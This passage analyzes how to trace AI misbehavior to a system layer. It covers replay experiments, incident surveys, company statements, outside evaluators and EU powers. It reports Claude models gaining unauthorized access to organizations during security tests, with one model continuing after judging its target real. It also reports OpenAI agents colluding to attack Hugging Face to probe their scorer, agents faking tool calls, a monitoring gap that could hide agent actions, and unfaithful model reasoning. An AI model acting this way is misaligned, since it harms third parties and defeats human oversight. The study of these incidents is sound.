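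Under CARE's rule for failures like this, a case goes to repair outside the model if the earliest defect is in a tool or another component. This applies even if the model made mistakes later, because those mistakes followed from bad information. The rule is sensible for choosing training data but less convincing as a judgment about cause, since it could excuse a model that overlooked a plain correction. The published account of this case doesn't give the final label.

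Over five rounds of training, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, or from about 36 to 11 of 559. GPT-5.4's rate was 4.60%. The drop is weak evidence that the attribution works, because training on reviewed corrections might have helped even if some labels were wrong, and engineers also changed the surrounding code between versions. *CARE* does not report how often its attributions are correct or how many failures it assigned to each component.

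### Four combinations of model and prompt

A replay that changes one layer can mislead when the fault depends on a combination of layers. Suppose the airline's engineer tests every combination of the layers' old and new versions on many conversations and counts the wrong answers. The error rates in this example are invented.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 3% |
| New model | 2% | 24% |

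The rate has risen by 23 points, from 1% to 24%. The new model adds 1 point by itself and the new prompt adds 2, so if their effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 4%. The remaining 20 points are the interaction:

$$24 - 2 - 3 + 1 = 20$$

If she had skipped the table and put the old prompt back, the rate would have fallen from 24% to 2%, and she could have reported that the prompt caused 22 of the 23 points. A colleague who put the old model back instead would have seen the rate fall to 3% and blamed the model for 21 points. Both would have been right that removing their factor removes most of the fault, because most of it occurs only when the new prompt and the new model are combined. But the two figures add up to 43 points, more than the 23-point increase, so they can't be separate shares of it.

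GPT-4o in Dubiński and colleagues' study came close to this pattern, since it misbehaved often only with both the training on insecure code and the coding prompt. Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code, by contrast, caused the same drop in both models tested, which suggests that the prompt's effect depended little on the model.

### Dividing the interaction

Companies and courts may want a single number for each layer. The Shapley value provides one. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the members of a coalition. The engineer imagines making the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each change adds across those orders.

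| Order of changes | Points added by the model | Points added by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 1 | 22 |
| Prompt first | 21 | 2 |
| Average | 11 | 12 |

For $n$ layers, the share of layer $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the possible orders, $B_\pi$ is the set of layers changed before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the rate of bad output when the layers in the set are new and the rest are old.

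The shares add up to 23, but the split is a convention. The experiment found 1 point for the model alone, 2 for the prompt alone and 20 that appear only when both are new. Shapley's rule divides those 20 equally. Someone else could assign the points by order of release. If the airline installed the new model on Monday and changed the prompt on Thursday, the prompt would get 22 points. A court might give most of the blame to whichever team had been warned about the combination. More replays can't show which method is right, because all of them are compatible with the same four rates.

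The split can also hide what it takes to fix the fault. Suppose the rate had been 24% with the new model alone, with the new prompt alone, and with both. Shapley's rule would give each layer 11.5 points, almost the same as before. But undoing either change nearly ends the fault in the first example, whereas here both must be undone. An engineer who undid each change separately would see no improvement and wrongly clear both. DeepSeek's website has this kind of fault with questions about Tiananmen, where either the filter or the weights would be enough to withhold an answer. The interaction in the second example is $24 - 24 - 24 + 1 = -23$. Its negative sign indicates that the two changes' effects overlap, which the Shapley shares do not show.

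The size of an interaction depends on whether one expects the effects to add or multiply. In the first example, the new model doubles the original 1% rate and the new prompt triples it, so the two together would give 4% if the effects added and 6% if they multiplied. A rate of 6% would therefore count as a 2-point interaction only if one expected the effects to add. A rate of 24% is well above both predictions.

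Replay results also apply only to the versions tested. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models began partly as an effect of a personality prompt, and training then carried it into the weights. Replaying GPT-5.5 could therefore show that the habit is in the weights without revealing the prompt that had encouraged it.

### Runs needed for each combination

The engineer can estimate how many runs she needs to tell two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart:

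$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets a false-alarm rate of 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 3%, the formula gives about 765 runs for each combination, and a slightly more exact version gives about 770. Filling the whole table takes roughly 3,100 runs.

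Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. About 40 runs with each model would usually be enough to tell 24% from 3%, so the engineer can quickly find out whether restoring the old model helps. Measuring the small effect of each change on its own takes many more runs, but she needs those measurements to calculate the interaction.

With 770 runs per combination, the margin of error on the interaction is about 3.5 points, so an estimate of 20 would leave little doubt that an interaction exists. It would still be unclear which layer deserves the larger Shapley share. With two layers, the shares always differ by the same amount as the two rates measured when only one layer is changed, here 3% and 2%. Telling those rates apart takes about 3,800 runs per combination, so with 770, shares of 12 points for the prompt and 11 for the model may differ only by chance.

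These numbers assume independent runs on a fair sample of conversations. Repeating one saved conversation 770 times measures the fault rate for that conversation only. Because the number of combinations doubles with each layer, testing an old and a new version of all seven layers would take 128 combinations and nearly 99,000 runs. It therefore makes sense to start with the layers that changed recently or that a signature points to.

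### How often surveys blame each component

An investigator who can't run enough replays, or no longer has the old versions, may want to know which components are usually at fault. The results of three surveys on this differ widely.

| Survey | Sample | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy | 150 incidents in products with several AI components | Retrieval 25.3%, generation 20.7%, tools 19.3%, orchestration 18.7%, integration 16.0% |
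| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's service for running models | Inference engine 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% |
| *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* | 705 failures reported by users of open models | Environment and infrastructure 45.7%, user configuration 25.4%, software defects 14.3%, data and input 11.8%, unknown 2.8% |

Orchestration is the code that decides which component runs next, and integration covers the handovers between components.

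Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies chose their incidents. Paul and Nandy took 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects, mostly around two popular toolkits, and 53 from a small number of companies. They required a documented root cause, which probably excluded many cases where layers interact, because those are the hardest to explain. Ranganathan and colleagues studied only incidents at two high severity levels, so a fault that made answers slightly worse for months might never qualify. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* collected its reports from the GitHub pages of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, starting with a search for words such as "error" and "crash".

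Crashes account for 61% of the GitHub reports, but misbehavior is much closer to wrong output than to a crash. Among the 239 reports of wrong output, environment and infrastructure faults cause 29%, down from 45.7% across all the reports, while software defects cause 26%, up from 14.3%. The 29% figure is therefore more relevant here than the 45.7%.

Pooling the surveys' 1,011 incidents would give a misleading average. About 70% of them are GitHub reports, so the result would mostly reflect the problems people have running open models. The surveys' categories also differ. A bug in constrained sampling, like the one that made Codex switch to Korean, would count as an engine failure at Microsoft, a software defect in the GitHub survey, and probably a generation failure for Paul and Nandy. The Microsoft and GitHub surveys have no category for what a model learned in training, so their figures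 can't show that the weights are rarely at fault.

Surveys also have to put an incident with several causes under one heading. Ranganathan and colleagues use whichever cause comes first in the incident summary. Paul and Nandy's most common type of generation failure, with 12 of 31 cases, is "hallucination under noisy context", in which the model invents something after receiving poor material. Counting the same 12 failures under retrieval would raise retrieval's share from 25% to 33% and lower generation's from 21% to 13%.

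In all three surveys, the people who sorted the incidents agreed closely with one another. This shows that they applied the same rules consistently, but their rules for dividing shared blame are still conventions. An investigator can reasonably take starting odds from a survey whose sample resembles her product, but none of the three samples closely matches an ordinary chat assistant.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

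A dispute from July 2026 shows how hard it is to assign blame when results for most combinations of layers are missing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests of their hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), after a similar incident at OpenAI, Anthropic looked for signs that its models could reach the internet from test environments that should have been sealed.

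Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, involving three models, in which this had happened. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration involving Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left a connection open. Anthropic considers this closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

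There is a good case for blaming the configuration, because no model could have reached an outside organization with the connection closed. The models were pursuing the task Anthropic had set, under a prompt that misdescribed where they were, and Anthropic says that none of them tried to escape or had aims of its own. The Citizen's *Claude gains unauthorised 'real-world' access in AI hacking scandal* (2026) also reports Anthropic's statement that its public products have guardrails that would have blocked this behavior, and that the test environments lacked them.

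The case for blaming the model rests on how the models behaved when they had reason to doubt the prompt. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that Claude Opus 4.7 continued in two of its four runs after recognizing that its target was probably real, reasoning that the target must still be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 also reasoned that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The open connection made the harm possible, but it doesn't explain why one model stopped and another continued. Training may well explain part of that difference.

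The evidence that the configuration was responsible is stronger than the evidence for the weights. Closing the connection would certainly have prevented all three incidents, whereas different weights might only have shortened them, since the research model had already gained access by the time it stopped. The comparison between models is also poorly controlled, because they were working on different exercises, and some exercises may have made the mistake easier than others. The figure of six in 141,006 doesn't measure how readily the models behave this way, because the denominator would have to be the number of runs in which the connection was open.

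A better test would run all three models through the same exercises in a properly sealed environment with simulated external systems, using both an accurate prompt and the false one for each exercise. If the models still behaved differently under the same prompt, the weights would be part of the cause. If the accurate prompt made all of them stop, the false statement would be a major cause, though the weights could still be partly responsible in any model that had ignored good evidence against the statement.

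Anthropic promised closer monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its partners' infrastructure. "We're approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone," it said. These measures address the configuration but would not change whatever led Opus 4.7 to continue, which could matter in a product that has internet access by design.

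## What each kind of investigator can establish

What an investigator can find out depends on her access and on the layer involved, since some layers leave traces that anyone can see and others leave them only in company records. Anthropic could study its misconfigured evaluations because it had records of the runs, while an airline passenger who is told the wrong refund period has only the answer on her screen.

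### Signatures and access by layer

None of these signatures is conclusive, so "confirm" here means making the rival layers unlikely.

| Layer | Visible signature | Least access needed to confirm it | What stays hidden even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (pretraining) | The fault persists across hosts, prompts and settings, and appears in the base checkpoint | Downloadable weights, including the base checkpoint | Which documents taught it, unless the developer publishes the training text |
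| Weights (post-training) | The fault begins with a new model version and persists without the system prompt | Downloadable checkpoints from before and after post-training | Which reward or training examples caused it |
| System prompt | The fault starts and stops abruptly, or one theme appears in unrelated answers, but not through the bare API | The exact text sent to the model | Who added the instruction, and why |
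| Retrieval | The error disappears with search off and returns when the investigator pastes in the page | Black-box access to a product that lets users turn search off | Private documents, and pages that ranked just below the cutoff |
| Tool output | The answer faithfully repeats a wrong value | The tool's raw reply | Why the tool returned that value |
| Inference code | The fault is intermittent, varies by host, or puts the wrong script into an answer | For open models, a trusted copy to compare with the host; for closed ones, the company's server records | Which operation failed, unless the company can reproduce the fault |
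| Wrapper | The fault depends on the session's age, the account or the app version | The requests the wrapper sends, which users can record only if it runs on their own machine | Code on the company's servers, and the reason for a change |
| Output filter | Text vanishes, or answers stop at one exact string | Browser traffic that labels the block | The word list or threshold, and any filter that rewrites text silently |

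Retrieval faults and output filters are often the easiest to check from outside. Although a system prompt is much simpler than a set of weights, it can be harder to investigate, because outsiders can download some weights but almost never get the exact text that reached the model. The last column is mostly reasons and decisions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to assign blame as well as find the fault.

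### Five investigators and one wrong answer

Suppose five people look into the airline assistant's claim that passengers have 90 days to request a refund.

A passenger with screenshots can establish that the assistant gave this answer, especially if other passengers independently saved the same one. She can't tell whether the figure came from an old policy page or from the weights. Some users have better records, such as the session files behind the Laurenzo analysis, which showed that Claude Code was reading fewer files before each edit but didn't show why.

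A researcher with API access can find out whether the developer's model outputs "90 days" outside the airline's product. She can also use output tests to detect whether the model's answers changed between two dates, but she can't determine whether the developer installed new weights or changed something else on its servers.

If the weights are downloadable, a researcher can put the correct policy in the context and see whether the model still gets the period wrong. This shows whether the weights, run correctly, are enough to cause the error. But she cannot know what text the airline's wrapper sent last Tuesday.

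If the airline gives an auditor access, she can replay Tuesday's saved request without the old policy page. If the error goes away in repeated runs, it depended on that page. She usually can't establish that the airline gave her every relevant record, and she may have agreed not to ask some questions.

A regulator with legal powers can demand to know who changed the system prompt, when, and who approved it, and can impose fines for misleading answers. It can't recover a request that nobody logged, or settle by law how to divide responsibility between the new model and the new prompt for a fault that occurs only when the two are combined.

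A regulator with a thousand pages of documents may know less about a particular answer than a researcher who can run the model ten thousand times, so these kinds of access can't be ranked simply. Even with full access, the statistics can be difficult. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel warns that moving from testing a model to testing a system, and then to testing several interacting agents, adds many more sources of variation to the result.

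### A chatbot's account of its own fault

When a user asks a chatbot why it gave a bad answer, the reply may be useful if the cause was in the context, because the model can repeat an instruction or a retrieved passage. But the model normally isn't told which server ran it, what the output filter deleted, or which paragraph the wrapper cut. An explanation that mentions any of these is a guess, even if it is correct.

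Models also leave out causes that were in the context. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The models wrote this reasoning before answering, so the figures may not apply to an explanation that a user asks for afterwards.

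There is some evidence, however, that a model's explanation of its own choices can contain real information about what training put into its weights. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as condos, giving each feature a randomly assigned importance. The training examples contained only the choices, yet the models could afterwards report, with some accuracy, how much each feature counted. Training the models to make such reports improved their accuracy.

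*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes a test closer to a product fault. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually said, correctly, that the word was an accident. When he also altered the model's earlier internal values to represent that word, Claude more often claimed to have intended it and gave a reason. An engineer who trusted that explanation would wrongly blame the weights for a word that other code had inserted.

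Nobody can tell whether an explanation is accurate or invented just by reading it. It is still worth testing if the proposed cause is something an investigator can change, such as a web page or a line in the prompt. The evidence then comes from replaying the interaction with that change.

### The company's statement

For many incidents, the only account of the cause comes from the company responsible, whose interests may affect which layer it names. Deleting a bad line from a system prompt fixes the problem, whereas a fault in the weights can affect every product built on them.

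Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company blames the prompt 90% of the time when the prompt is at fault and 45% of the time when the weights are. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so if the company blames the prompt, an investigator who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1 that the prompt is at fault. The company's statement is useful evidence, but far from conclusive.

Details that outsiders can check, such as the code in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, are stronger evidence because a false one is risky to publish. By contrast, xAI's July 2025 statement, as published, gave no test results. Statements that hurt the company, such as OpenAI's admission that its own reward had encouraged the goblins, are also more believable than statements that help it.

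A company's statement can be honest and still be wrong or incomplete, as Anthropic's first notice about its 2025 bugs was. Early statements therefore deserve less weight, whatever the company's motives.

Companies also have good reasons to publish less than investigators want. A detailed postmortem gives critics more to quote, and harsh reactions may discourage the company from publishing another. Logs contain customers' conversations. A filter's exact threshold would help people get around it, and a description of how a model was trained would help competitors. These reasons justify withholding particular facts, but they are less convincing for omitting how many prompts a company tested or how often the fault appeared, since such counts usually reveal little about customers or security.

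A company can instead show confidential evidence to outsiders and let them report on it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It also gave access to researchers who would publish their own report.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI invited three researchers to study what the agents did, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They received over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged,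 and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating through an internal software repository, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. These agents had worked out how to produce the answers but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers.

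Several layers contributed. The repository was a tool that let agents see one another's activity, and messages from other agents then entered each agent's context. OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers for the evaluation, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions. About 95% of the participating agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. That split doesn't measure how readily each model misbehaves, because it depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

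OpenAI had deactivated the main model and closed it even to its own researchers, so METR could not run it for a controlled replay. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, including what the agents did, what instructions they had and whether they concealed their actions, but not how the behavior arose in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests, but METR could not pursue this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently played a part. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

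The investigation also shows why an auditor should ask how a company selected its records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, so almost every agent in the sample would look like an attacker. After the researchers raised the problem, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen because the agents had used the message board. The researchers then traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them and estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

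Even raw transcripts were imperfect evidence. At least 7% contained tool calls that agents had faked, though these were small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning could also be wrong about causes. The agent that started the main message board concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realizing that its own message had prompted them.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It made errors that took them some time to catch, and it often accepted the agents' justifications. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called it "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The message counts are more trustworthy than the accounts of motive, because people can check a count with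 a simple search but would have to read very long transcripts to check a motive.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the published quotations from raw reasoning to thirty. METR says that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions about the text. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, argued that no one should call the work independent while future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The objection is fair as a description of the terms, but METR did publish damaging findings, and its account of what it could not examine lets readers judge the gaps.

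### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators would work alongside employees instead of arriving after an incident.

OpenAI had already given outside evaluators internal access on a small scale. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, by Soni and Mehraj, reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system from July 21 to August 11. The researchers could read internal code and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also estimated that only 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR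 finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. An outsider with only API access could not have learned any of this. However, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

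Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such ties. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers access close to that of its own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block the researchers' publications, but it can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

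OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's work bears most directly on which layer misbehavior comes from, because its team of six will receive training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes to training, the kind of evidence METR lacked in August. Apollo plans to publish a report on whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

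Employees' willingness to talk may matter as much as the contracts. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators who depend on interviews to understand how a company built its datasets would learn less, even with the same access to files.

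### The European Commission's powers

Companies can withdraw access they grant voluntarily, but the European Union can demand access. In May 2026, the Commission still depended on companies to offer it, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described. On August 2, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

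Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Providers that give incomplete or misleading information face fines. If the information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. An investigator with these powers could run some controlled comparisons that METR could not, if the provider still had the model in working order.

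The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. In one set, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies for overdue summaries of their training data. Such a summary could help an investigator judge whether a model might have learned something in pretraining, but she couldn't search it for a particular sentence.

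The companies' answers to the safety questions left gaps. On November 6, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A legal demand can't solve that problem, because a company can only hand over what it has noticed or recorded.

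It is also disputed whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply, while a Commission official argued that it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. As of that mid-October report, the Commission had found no breach.

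Divided supervision also makes ordinary products harder to investigate. According to Mondaq, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, products built by the same company as the model, and AI built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others. If an airline builds its assistant on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the weights, and a national authority supervises the airline's system prompt and wrapper. If a wrong refund period resulted from both companies' layers, the two regulators would have to share evidence. Each would also be checking compliance with its own rules, and might do so without identifying the layer that caused the answer.

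Much of the regime currently relies on what providers say about themselves. An open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) criticizes the Act's most demanding obligations for this and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims. The Commission is working on secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would let the Commission test a model's weights directly, but to explain a particular bad answer it would still need the company's record of what the model received.
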